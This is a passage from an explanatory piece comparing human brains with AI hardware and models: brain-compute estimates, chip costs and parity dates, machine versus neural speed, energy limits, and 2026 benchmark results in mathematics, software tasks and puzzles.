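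*High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) gives much higher estimates than the others, at 8.6 × 10¹⁶ to 1.7 × 10¹⁸ by one method and 6.2 × 10¹⁸ by another. The lower range corresponds to 86 billion neurons multiplied by 1,000 to 10,000 operations per firing and 1,000 to 2,000 firings a second. Neurons can't fire faster than that because they have to recover after each spike, and hardly any come close. With Carlsmith's 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, the same multiplication gives roughly 10¹³ to 10¹⁵. As with Kurzweil, the assumed firing rate accounts for most of the disagreement.

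Better measurements could settle some of this, but they aren't close. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues write in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that nobody has yet recorded every spike from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain, even a worm's. They also consider it unresolved which biological details matter. So 10¹⁵ is a reasonable default, but it could easily be wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction.

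### What one brain's worth of chips costs

Epoch AI's price-performance figure for the average AI chip at the end of 2025 works out at about 8.8 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per dollar at 16-bit precision. The best chip in the same data delivers about 2.2 × 10¹¹. Dividing the brain estimates by these figures gives the cost of the chips:

| Brain estimate | Average chip | Best chip | When $1,000 of average chips would be enough |
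|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ (Moravec) | $1,100 | $440 | 2026 |
| 10¹⁵ (Carlsmith) | $11,400 | $4,400 | 2032 |
| 2 × 10¹⁶ (Kurzweil) | $229,000 | $89,000 | 2039 |

The last column assumes that chips keep improving by 49% a year. The prices are again for chips alone, running at their theoretical peak.

Moravec predicted in 1998 that machines would make economic sense as substitutes for people once a brain-scale computer cost about $1,000, and that this would happen in the 2020s. He was about right on the price if the brain does 10¹⁴ operations per second, as he estimated. Chips that fast cost $1,100, and although a complete computer would cost more, $1,000 in 1998 was worth nearly $2,000 in today's money. In a 2005 appendix, Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second around 2023, but at the end of 2025 it bought less than a hundredth of that.

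Moravec was wrong about who would buy the big machines. He thought nobody would tie up a $20 million supercomputer to make one artificial person "when millions of inexpensive original-model humans are available", but AI companies now spend far more than that on a single data centre. They do so for a reason he gave in the same essay, which is that big computers at the factory could do the training and every customer could then have a copy. The cost of a supercomputer, very high if it replaces only one worker, can then be spread over millions of users.

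### Twenty million chips against eight billion brains

By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold AI chips with the combined power of about 20 million H100s, Epoch AI estimates. At about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, they could do 2 × 10²² FLOP/s. If a brain also does 10¹⁵, then 8.2 billion people do 8.2 × 10²⁴, which puts people ahead by about 410 to 1. A stock that grows 2.5-fold a year catches up after t years, where 2.5ᵗ = 410. So

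t = ln 410 / ln 2.5 ≈ 6.6 years,

which is the middle of 2032. Other assumptions move the date:

| Brain estimate | People's lead at the end of 2025 | Parity at 2.25× a year | Parity at 2.5× a year | Parity at 3.3× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ FLOP/s | 4 to 1 | 2027 | 2027 | 2027 |
| 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 410 to 1 | 2033 | 2032 | 2031 |
| 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 41,000 to 1 | 2039 | 2037 | 2034 |

If the world's stock of AI computing keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, each extra factor of ten in the brain estimate delays parity by only two and a half years. Estimates of the brain that differ ten-thousandfold then give dates only ten years apart. For high brain estimates, though, the growth required is very implausible. At 10²¹ FLOP/s per brain, parity would come around 2047, after the stock had grown 400-million-fold.

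The rate of 2.5 comes from an October 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, which found that the computing power of newly sold chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In 2023 the rate was roughly sixfold. These figures measure sales, but if sales keep rising steadily, the total stock soon grows at about the same rate. An earlier Epoch AI estimate, covering sales since 2022, was 3.3-fold a year, with an uncertainty range of 2.7 to 4.1. AI 2027, a forecasting project, assumed in its *Compute Forecast* that the stock would grow 2.25-fold a year until the end of 2027.

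All these rates depend on spending that rises every year. If companies kept buying at their 2025 level and only the chips improved, matching humanity at 10¹⁵ per brain would take about thirteen years instead of six or seven. Buying enough chips to do it at once, at 2025 prices, would cost about $94 trillion, nearly as much as the world's annual output. Forecasts of data-centre power use also give reason to expect slower growth. Sharma uses them to project 10⁷ to 10⁸ brain-equivalents of AI computing by 2030, at 10¹⁶ per brain. Growth of 2.5-fold a year would give about 2 × 10⁸, twice the top of that range.

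The size of today's stock of AI computing is less uncertain. Sharma estimates from electricity use that the world had 1.8 × 10²¹ to 1.1 × 10²² FLOP/s in 2024. Epoch AI finds from chip sales that the stock tripled during 2025, which implies about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s at the start of that year, within Sharma's range. Epoch AI thinks that only 12 to 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025. The unit also compares chips by their peak 8-bit operations, and an H100 can do about twice as many of these per second as 16-bit operations. But a factor of two changes the date of parity by only about nine months.

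In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil put the computing capacity of the whole human race at 10²⁶ calculations per second. He expected the computers built each year to reach that total in the early 2030s, according to the reconstruction in AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015). AI Impacts objects that this compares one year's production of computers with everyone alive, though it thinks the difference is probably small in practice. If AI chip sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, they will reach 10²⁶ around 2035. That is surprisingly close to his date, given how far chips have fallen behind his price curve. Part of the explanation is that AI investment alone has nearly reached the trillion dollars a year he assumed would be spent on computation by 2030.

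### What counting operations leaves out

FLOP/s measure a computer's speed but not its memory. Moravec put the brain's memory at 10¹⁴ bytes, one for each synapse. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so it would take about 1,250 of them to match the brain's memory, even if a single chip matches its speed. Software that thinks as well as a person might not need to store that much, but Zanichelli and colleagues report that memory and the connections between chips have replaced raw processing power as the main hardware obstacles to simulating a mammal's brain.

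A larger omission is software. A machine can match a brain's hardware without having a person's abilities. Anyone can buy an H100 for about $26,000, but nobody can yet make one do everything a person does. A machine can also win at a single task long before its hardware matches a brain, as Deep Blue did when it beat the best human chess player with a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain.

AI researchers argued about whether hardware or theory was holding them back. Moravec recalls that in the 1970s his adviser, John McCarthy, held that existing computers were already powerful enough and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs, which McCarthy jokingly put at two Newtons and three Einsteins. Moravec disagreed, noting that AI programs ran at about 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990 and that robots began to drive long distances only after the hardware improved. Events since then have mostly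 favoured Moravec, because modern AI is built by training, which uses computing power and data to produce programs that nobody would have known how to write. Still, the same hardware can do very different amounts of work. According to a November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's list, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold.

Estimates of the brain's running speed don't cover the computing needed to train a machine. Carlsmith gives the example of an image classifier that uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to label one picture but took about 10¹⁹ FLOP, a billion times more, to train. A company that could afford to run a machine as capable as a person might have far too little money to train one.

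Whether people learn more efficiently than machines depends on how much computing a brain does. *GATE* estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 10²⁵ FLOP. If a brain does 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, it would need more than 300 years to do that much computing. Since GPT-4 still could not do many things that a teenager can, this would mean that people learn far more efficiently than machines did in 2023. If a brain does 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, it would need only about three years, and GPT-4 would seem to have learned quickly by comparison.

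## Which limits bind brains but not machines?

Even if a chip and a brain do the same number of operations per second, they work very differently. A brain relies on billions of slow cells working at once, and it can't be copied, paused or moved to a new body. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed ten advantages he expected machine minds to have. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints the passage. The last column below shows whether each advantage mainly makes thinking faster, adds more thinkers or makes the thinking better.

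| Difference | Brain | Machine | Mainly raises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching speed | At most about 200 times a second | About 2 billion times a second | Speed |
| Signal speed | At most 120 metres a second | 300 million metres a second | Speed |
| Number of parts | Under 100 billion neurons, in a skull | A warehouse of chips, or several | Number and quality |
| Memory | Four or five items in mind at once | As much as the owner installs | Quality |
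| Stamina and lifespan | Tires in hours, declines after some decades | Runs day and night, and can move to new chips | Number |
| Editing | Hard and risky | Easy to try on a copy | Quality |
| Copying | Two decades to raise an adult | As long as copying a file | Number |
| Shared goals | Groups rarely agree fully | Copies can start with the same goal | Number |
| Shared memory | Slow teaching | Swapping data files | Number and quality |
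| New abilities | Built-in circuits for seeing and talking | Could add circuits for engineering or business | Quality |

### Faster parts, but how much faster thought?

The difference in the first row looks the most dramatic, at a factor of ten million. Neurons are so slow that anything a brain does in under a second can involve little more than a hundred steps in sequence. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, allows for a thousand transistor operations to do the work of one neural firing. Machines would then still be about ten thousand times faster.

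But a processor does very little thinking in one clock tick. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* works out the delay for a large language model from around 2024. Such a model has about 100 layers, each with at least two large matrix multiplications that must run one after the other, and a chip needed about 100 microseconds to do one efficiently. Each token (a word or part of a word) therefore took 200 × 100 microseconds, or 20 milliseconds, which works out to 50 tokens or roughly 20 words a second. A fast typist manages two words a second, so the model wrote only about ten times faster than a person, even though its components were ten million times faster than the brain's.

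The essay concludes that models did not think faster than people in any meaningful sense, which understates a tenfold speed advantage. Engineers can also increase the speed by using more hardware. One engineer replied that hardware with a separate circuit for every connection in the network could run about a million times faster than a brain, though a model the size of GPT-3.5 would need about 310,000 times as much silicon as one H100. The engineer didn't expect anyone to build it, because using the silicon to run many slower copies would make more money.

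### More thinkers, and better ones

Copying is probably the most important item in the table. A child inherits none of what its parents learned, whereas a new copy of a program starts with everything the original had learned. An owner can also pause a program for a year and restart it with its memory intact. Bostrom imagines a billion copies synchronising their memories every hour, so that each gains what the others have just learned. This requires a common memory format, which identical programs have automatically.

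Identical copies of a machine tend to make the same mistakes, so a thousand of them checking each other's work may catch fewer errors than a thousand different people of the same ability.

The advantages that would improve the quality of thought are the hardest to quantify. A larger working memory might let a machine grasp at once a relationship that a person has to work through in steps, and engineers can test an edit on a copy of the machine and keep it only if it helps. Size is a less convincing advantage. A brain must be smaller than 0.11 cubic metres for a signal to cross it and return within 10 milliseconds, while an electronic system with the same delay could be as large as a dwarf planet. But a human brain is already about eighty times smaller than that maximum, so the skull and the food supply must limit its size long before signal speed does. Size alone also does not produce technology,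 since sperm whales have brains five times the size of human ones and have not built machines.

Bostrom thought that faster, more numerous and better minds would each suit different tasks. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a summary of his chapter on these minds, he also thought that each kind could eventually create the others. That is plausible for speed and number, but Vinge's example of a dog's mind that runs faster without gaining human insight is a reason to doubt it for quality.

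### Ten bits a second

One measurement suggests that people are slow at more than long calculations. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second, where one bit is enough to settle an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. For a fast typist copying a manuscript, the calculation is

2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second.

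A keyboard has dozens of keys, but English is so predictable that each letter carries only about one bit. Expert typists rely on this predictability and slow down sharply when typing random letters.

To test whether the fingers are the bottleneck, Zheng and Meister look at people who solve Rubik's cubes blindfolded, who must take in the whole puzzle before they start. The cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ arrangements, or 2⁶⁵, and a record-holder inspected it for 5.5 seconds, which gives 65 / 5.5 ≈ 12 bits per second with hardly any movement. Memory contests give similar results. One champion memorised a shuffled pack of cards, which has 2²²⁶ possible orders, in 12.74 seconds, or about 18 bits per second. Another memorised 1,467 binary digits in five minutes, or about 5 bits per second. Professional players of the video game StarCraft reach about 10 bits per second.

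Some of Zheng and Meister's collected figures are higher, including 39 bits per second for speech and 28 to 45 for reading. The speech figure is probably too high because it ignores most of the context. *From "um" to "yeah"* (2024) used a language model to measure how predictable each word was from the conversation so far, and found about 13 bits per second.

The senses take in far more information than people use. Each eye has 6 million cone cells, each able to transmit about 270 bits per second, or 1.6 billion in total. Zheng and Meister therefore say that people use about one bit in every 100 million. The ratio depends on where one measures, since the retina compresses the picture before sending it to the brain. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, cite an estimate of only 10 million bits per second for the retina's output, scaled up from guinea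 pig data. On that figure, people still use only one bit in a million.

Critics mostly object to what the 10 bits leave out. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that the total would be vastly higher if it included the unconscious signals that keep people upright or help them recover from a trip. For conscious tasks, however, he called the argument "pretty airtight". Paradromics, which makes brain implants and so has a stake in the debate, calculates that describing a person's posture takes about 465 bits per second, from 14 groups of joints with ten positions each, sampled ten times a second. This calculation repeats the mistake of counting the keys on the keyboard, because posture is highly predictable from what it was a tenth of a second earlier.

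Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, gives a better reason not to read too much into the number. The number covers only choices between possible actions, not their execution, which relies on the muscles, the spinal cord and years of practice. A short sentence can also call up a great deal of knowledge that the listener already has. And a president's decision whether to go to war counts as one bit however good it is, because the measure doesn't account for the quality of a choice.

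By the same arithmetic, a model writing 20 words a second produces about 100 bits per second, only ten times as much as the typist. The larger difference is that people follow one train of thought at a time. Even chess grandmasters consider candidate moves one after another, whereas a computer can examine thousands at once. Nobody knows why people can't think in parallel, though Zheng and Meister suspect that thinking reuses circuits that evolved to steer an animal through one place at a time. The slow rate of human thought also limits how well people can check machines. Adults read non-fiction at 238 words a minute, according to Xie and Alanwar, so one model from 2024 could write about five times as fast as a person could read.

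Zheng and Meister use the same rate to estimate how much a person knows. Someone who memorised at champion speed, day and night for a hundred years, would take in less than 4 gigabytes. The genome adds at most 0.8 gigabytes. The total is a tiny fraction of Moravec's estimate of the brain's storage, and an H100's fast memory could hold it sixteen times over. Zheng and Meister doubt that unconscious learning adds much, and cite kittens raised among vertical stripes, whose visual brains rewired themselves. The rewiring amounted to about two bits, because it only narrowed the range of likely angles. The example is weak evidence about skills such as riding a bicycle, so the total may well be too low.

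### What brains do cheaply

The brain saves energy by sending few signals and sending them slowly. Xie and Alanwar report that in the human cortex, sending signals between neurons takes 35 times as much energy as the computing itself. The whole brain runs on about 20 watts, while an H100 GPU draws 700. If the brain does 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, roughly what an H100 does, it uses about 1/35 of the power for the same work.

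That ratio depends heavily on how much computation the brain is estimated to do. At 10¹³ FLOP/s, the chip would already be about three times as efficient as the brain, and at 10¹⁷ it would be 3,500 times less efficient. Sharma puts the brain's advantage between about 30 and 3,000. The 700-watt figure also excludes the rest of the data centre. Epoch AI estimates that servers, networking and cooling multiply a chip's power by 2.44, which brings an H100 to about 1,700 watts and the ratio to 85. It seems fair to also count the body that keeps the brain alive, which uses about 100 watts and brings the ratio down to 17.

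The gap is shrinking. According to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), efficiency has been doubling every two years. At that rate, a 35-fold gap would take ln 35 / ln 1.4 ≈ 10.6 years to close, or until around 2033 if we count from the H100's release in 2022. Even now, the gap adds little cost. At 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, the top of the range for US prices since 2000 in Ostrovsky's *What you need to know about AI energy use* (2026), electricity for an H100 and its share of the building costs 34 cents an hour.

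Training a model can take far more energy than a brain uses while growing up. A brain running on 20 watts for twenty years uses about 3,500 kilowatt-hours, as much as an American household uses in four months. Ostrovsky writes that the final training of Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025, used as much energy as a town of 4,000 Americans uses in a year. Developers only have to train each model once, though, while every new person needs another 3,500 kilowatt-hours.

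Brains also learn language from far fewer words than large models do. Xie and Alanwar report that a person has heard or read 30 million to 400 million words by the age of 20, and that developers train a large model on a thousand to a hundred thousand times as much language. Vision can't be the main reason for the difference, because children born blind also become fluent speakers. The AI researcher Yann LeCun calculates that a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes, fifty times the text in the largest training sets, but with the lower estimate of the retina's output, 16,000 waking hours come to only about 7 × 10¹³ bytes, less than four times the text. Evolution must supply some of the head start, although whatever it supplies has to fit in the genome's 0.8 gigabytes.

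In *Ecology of Intelligence*, the physicist Frank Wilczek (2019) credited brains with other strengths. They use all three dimensions, repair themselves and connect each neuron to thousands of others, whereas a unit in a chip connects to perhaps a hundred. He thought engineers could soon imitate the first two. He was much less hopeful about matching the connections, or about growing a machine from parts that reproduce themselves, as cells do.

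### Does energy rule out superintelligence?

Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, argue that a machine far more intelligent than people would need more power than any country can generate. Their equation is

E(ASI) = E(brain) × f × G × s,

where E(brain) is the power a brain uses (they take 12 watts), f is how many times less efficient computers are, G is the number of people the machine has to match, and s is how far it has to surpass them. They set s at 3, because a human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's. With f = 2.7 × 10¹³ and G = 8 billion, the machine needs 7.8 × 10²⁴ watts, trillions of times US generating capacity. Even to surpass one person it needs about 10¹⁵ watts, roughly 800 times US capacity.

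Nearly everything depends on f. Stiefel and Coggan took it from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a mouse's brain in biological detail, which used 270 kilowatts for more than eight hours to reproduce one second of activity in 10 million neurons. They scaled this up to a human brain and multiplied by the 30,000-fold slowdown. But this measures the energy needed to imitate cells, which, as with Carlsmith's bridge, may be very different from the energy needed to achieve what the cells achieve. Stiefel and Coggan answer that any substitute must do the same amount of computation. Their only evidence for this is the complexity of neurons, and they don't count machines' successes at particular tasks as evidence against it.

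An H100 chip in a data centre uses 1,700 watts. If a brain does 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, as Carlsmith estimates, a machine built from H100s with three times the brain's computing power needs about 5 kilowatts. If a brain does 10²¹ FLOP/s, at the top of the range of estimates, the machine needs 5 gigawatts. Epoch AI estimates that running all the AI chips sold up to the end of 2025 would take 30 gigawatts, six times as much.

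Energy is a much more serious obstacle to outdoing everyone at once. Running three times the computing power of 8 billion brains on H100s would take about 41 terawatts, some 34 times US generating capacity. But most people's thinking goes into living their own lives. In a preprint version, *A Hard Energy Use Limit of Artificial Superintelligence*, Stiefel and Coggan instead counted only the planning and coordination of technology and society. They put this at the equivalent of 8 million full-time brains, though they warned that the figure was probably too low. On that estimate, the power needed falls to 41 gigawatts. Ostrovsky expects AI data centres in the United States alone to reach 100 gigawatts by the end of the decade if current trends continue. So energy limits how many machine thinkers there can be and how soon, but it is no good reason to think a superhuman one is impossible.

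### How far physics would let machines go

Landauer's bound, which Carlsmith used to cap his estimates for the brain, is the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. It equals kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature, or about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. An H100 uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per floating point operation, roughly 250 million times the bound. Each operation erases many bits, so the room for improvement is smaller than that. Even closing the full gap would take only 57 years if efficiency improved by 40% a year. Sharma estimates that the brain is about a million times less efficient than the bound allows.

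Landauer's bound applies only to erasing information. A computer that never erased anything could in principle avoid it, though Stiefel and Coggan doubt that such a machine could run fast enough to be useful.

Another physicist, Seth Lloyd, used quantum mechanics to derive a limit on the speed of computation. A system with energy E can perform at most 2E/πħ basic operations per second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (2025) uses the same relation to argue that faster computation always requires more energy. A kilogram of matter contains mc², or 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, so it could perform about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. That is 35 orders of magnitude more than an H100, but a computer running at that rate would have to turn its entire mass into energy, and would behave more like a nuclear explosion than a chip.

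## On which tasks are machines ahead of people now, and on which behind?

As of late 2026, machines are ahead of people on many tasks whose answers a computer can check, including some of the hardest problems in mathematics. People still lead on much of the work that takes judgment and on some physical tasks. The direct way to compare them is to give both the same tasks.

### What makes a comparison fair

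Aguilera Briones (2026) points out in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that the phrase "better than the average human" leaves at least three things open: which humans, which tasks and what conditions. Three well-known tests differ widely on these points. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, times professionals on software tasks in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) ask easy questions in *Humanity's First Exam*, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports on puzzle games that come with no instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal for themselves.

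| Test | People tested | Their conditions | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's software tasks | Professionals with about five years' experience | Generally the same instructions and tools as the AI | Average time of those who succeeded |
| Kelly and colleagues' easy questions | Four people per question | Pen and paper, no calculator or web search | Share of first answers that were right |
| ARC Prize's puzzle games | About 500 members of the public | No scratch pad and no computer code | Median number of actions among those who finished a level |

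These choices affect who seems to be ahead. ARC Prize reports that humans can solve 100% of its games, which means that at least one person finished each game. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* shows that only two of twelve people finished one game, while nine of thirteen finished another. METR's professionals are skilled but have never seen the project before, so a two-hour task in METR's sense is one that a new hire could do in two hours. An employee who knows the code might need much less time.

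A test's answer key can also be wrong. *Humanity's Last Exam* is a very hard test written by experts, and *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) found that 16 of 99 closely reviewed physics questions in it had reference answers that were incorrect or physically impossible. A person or machine that answered those questions correctly would lose marks.

The number of tries matters most, because over enough tries even an unreliable machine is likely to succeed at least once, and even a very reliable one is likely to fail at least once. Suppose a machine has a one in a thousand chance of solving a problem, and one success is enough. If 10,000 copies try independently, the chance that all of them fail is 0.999^10,000, or about 0.005%, so at least one will almost certainly solve it. Now suppose a machine gets a routine task wrong one time in a thousand, and one failure is too many. Its chance of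 completing 10,000 such tasks without a mistake is also about 0.005%.

### Mathematics

A mathematical proof only has to be found once, and a computer can then check every step. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem of whether the equations of fluid flow can break down when the flow starts out smooth. About 10,000 AI agents took 88 hours to prove that the equations can break down, with speeds becoming infinite, under a smooth outside force. In November the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge used AI heavily to prove the same without any outside force.

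The Riemann hypothesis was proved with AI in the same month. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859, and it concerns the points where a certain function equals zero, which govern how the prime numbers are spread out. The proof also covers a more general version of the hypothesis and is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step.

In October AI had also refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption in computer science. It held that the time needed to solve a puzzle called 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of variables. In 3-SAT, one has to make a long list of simple logical conditions true at the same time. OpenAI and Anthropic each announced an AI-made refutation, and Anthropic said its model had found the core algorithm without human input.

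These results put machines ahead of people on problems that the best human mathematicians had tried and failed to solve, in some cases for more than a century. But they are the best cases, and we can infer little from them about how often a machine solves the next problem it is given. The evidence from a fixed set of problems is nearly as strong. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model of that name scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems.

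Mathematicians have also started to rely on AI in their ordinary work. Epoch AI found that the share of mathematics preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August. Only 6% credited AI with a substantial research contribution, but acknowledgments probably understate AI use, since some authors won't mention it.

### Longer and longer software tasks

METR measures the difficulty of a software task by how long it takes a skilled person. It fits a curve to each model's results, showing how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. The time horizon does not measure how long the model works. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

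GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, meaning it had a 50% chance of solving tasks that take a person that long. That chance is an average across tasks. Among tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest.

The longest measured horizon was about five hours in January 2026, according to Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's evidence in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week. The horizon has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months, which is about tenfold growth in a year.

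The human times in this comparison are less reliable than the machine results. In January, METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the others. For Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model with a horizon of about 12 hours, Cotra gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with its old set of tasks, and the November update added longer tasks. The rapid growth is well established, but the estimate of "a work week" could easily be off by a factor of two.

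### Mistakes on easy questions

Kelly and colleagues start from the contrast between these achievements and the elementary mistakes that the same kind of model makes. Their exam has 136 groups of four questions. The questions in each group require the same skill but differ in details such as names or layout. The researchers put each question to 18 models six times.

The five best models were right 96 to 98% of the time on a single try, but their chance of getting all four versions right four times each, or sixteen right answers in a row, averaged only 86%. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, was right on 97.8% of single tries. If its mistakes were random, it would get sixteen in a row right only about 70% of the time (0.978¹⁶). It did so 92.4% of the time because most of its mistakes were on the same few questions.

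Nobody knows whether people would do better, because Kelly and colleagues gave each person only one try at one version of a question. People were right 90.8% of the time. If their mistakes were random, they would get sixteen in a row right only 21% of the time. Their mistakes probably cluster too, which would make the true figure higher, but it could still be well below the best models' 86%.

On a single try, 12 of the 18 models beat the people, even though the selection of questions favoured people in two ways. The researchers kept a question only if at least one AI model had failed it during the exam's development and at least three of four people had solved it. The exam is therefore weak evidence that people are more dependable than the best models, though it is good evidence that models are less dependable than their results in mathematics suggest.

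Different tasks are hard for people and for machines. People did best on questions about pictures and worst on arithmetic, rule-following and logic, while models did the opposite. Across 19 kinds of question, those that were easier for people tended to be harder for models (the correlation between human and machine accuracy was −0.64). Misreading pictures accounted for 73% of the models' wrong answers. The most common of these errors were misjudging a position, direction or path, and miscounting objects, often by one.

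More reasoning helps models little with questions about pictures. When Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ran at low instead of high effort, its consistency score fell by 42 percentage points on mathematical and rule-following questions but only 3 points on vision questions. A model that misperceives a picture can still get the answer wrong, however long it reasons.

Models from different companies also tend to fail on the same version of a question. In one group of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version but mostly solved the other three. A model from one company may therefore be a poor check on a model from another.

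Physical tasks are another weak area, at least for general-purpose models. When the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had language models control a simulated humanoid robot in ten tasks, the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. That is remarkable for a program that learned mostly from text, but a household robot would have to fail much less often to be useful.

### Work without an answer key

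People have a larger lead in work where no computer can check the result. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's offices. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, not even the two with the highest overall benchmark scores. This is a small test at one employer, but it compares machines with people who know their jobs, unlike METR's contractors.

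METR's November update included similar tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. OpenAI has similarly reported that its models do worse on real tasks set by employees than on METR's original tasks, which are easier to check.

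Software shows the difference within a single profession. Code can pass every automatic test and still be clumsy, hard to maintain or not what the project wanted. METR found that agents perform substantially worse when it judges their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, grades changes to a program by whether the people who maintain it would accept them. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% in November, the best result in the company's comparison. Maintainers also reject plenty of human work, so this score alone does not show that professional programmers are ahead, but it is much less impressive than a time horizon of a work week.

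The most likely reason for the pattern is how developers train models. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works very well when a computer can check success in seconds, as with a proof or a software test. It is much harder to apply when success is vague or takes years to show, as when choosing a research direction.

### Does "smarter than humans" mean anything?

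Results this uneven might suggest that nobody can say whether machines or people are smarter, as the technology writer Kevin Kelly argued in 2017. He wrote that intelligence is a mixture of many kinds of thinking, not a single quantity like loudness, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. He pointed out that nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse and an octopus by intelligence, and that a squirrel remembers where it hid thousands of acorns, which no person could do.

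A single scale of ability describes AI models better than Kevin Kelly's argument would suggest. Epoch AI reported in January 2026 that a model which does well on benchmarks in one domain tends to do well in others. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one number. Claude Fable 5.2 set the record of 174 in November, and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Models without this ability have improved by 6 points a year.

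The differences between subjects are small by comparison. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives GPT-6 Astra 170 on a mathematics version of the index and 164 on a software version, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 led with 167. At a gain of 14 points a year, GPT-6 Astra's software ability was about five months behind its mathematics.

But a scale that ranks models against each other may not work for people. Models resemble one another because companies build them in similar ways from similar data. The correlation of −0.64 in Kelly and colleagues' exam suggests that people would not fit neatly anywhere on that scale, since what is hard for a model is often easy for a person. Kevin Kelly was right about this, and a claim that AI has passed "the human level" in general is almost meaningless.

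"Smarter than humans" still has a meaning, though, because it can mean better at every task, which requires no common scale. A decathlete who beats another in all ten events is the better athlete however the judges weigh the events. Kevin Kelly accepted that machines would exceed people in many ways but predicted that "no one entity will do all we do better", because engineers can't optimise everything at once. His prediction has held so far, but his reason looks weaker because GPT-6 Astra, a single general-purpose model, scored 98% on its mathematics test, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench, a test of computer security skills.

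Whether one machine can do everything also matters little for obsolescence. Kevin Kelly compared AI with industrial machinery, where no single machine beats an average person at every physical task. Together, though, cranes, trucks and looms took over most heavy physical work. An employer who can use a different program for each job doesn't need one that is good at all of them.

Kevin Kelly also saw no evidence in 2017 that machine intelligence was growing exponentially. METR's time horizon is now growing exponentially, but the Epoch index has risen in a straight line over the same period. Both can be true because, as with chess ratings, the shape of the growth depends on the scale. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI ability has equal steps like those on a thermometer, so benchmarks can usually show that one model is better than another, but not how many times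 better.

### How fast are people's leads shrinking?

ARC Prize designed the ARC-AGI series to test what people can do easily and machines can't. The tasks need no specialist knowledge, only basic ideas about objects, shapes and small numbers that children typically have before the age of four (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). The best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24% on the second version. When ARC Prize (2026) launched the third version in March, the best AI systems scored 0.26%. Within eight months, GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9%.

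It got that score while keeping its hidden reasoning from one move to the next. When it could keep only written notes, its best score was 62.7%. ARC Prize thinks a machine with general intelligence should also succeed with notes alone. But human players remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so the higher score is arguably the fairer one to compare with theirs.

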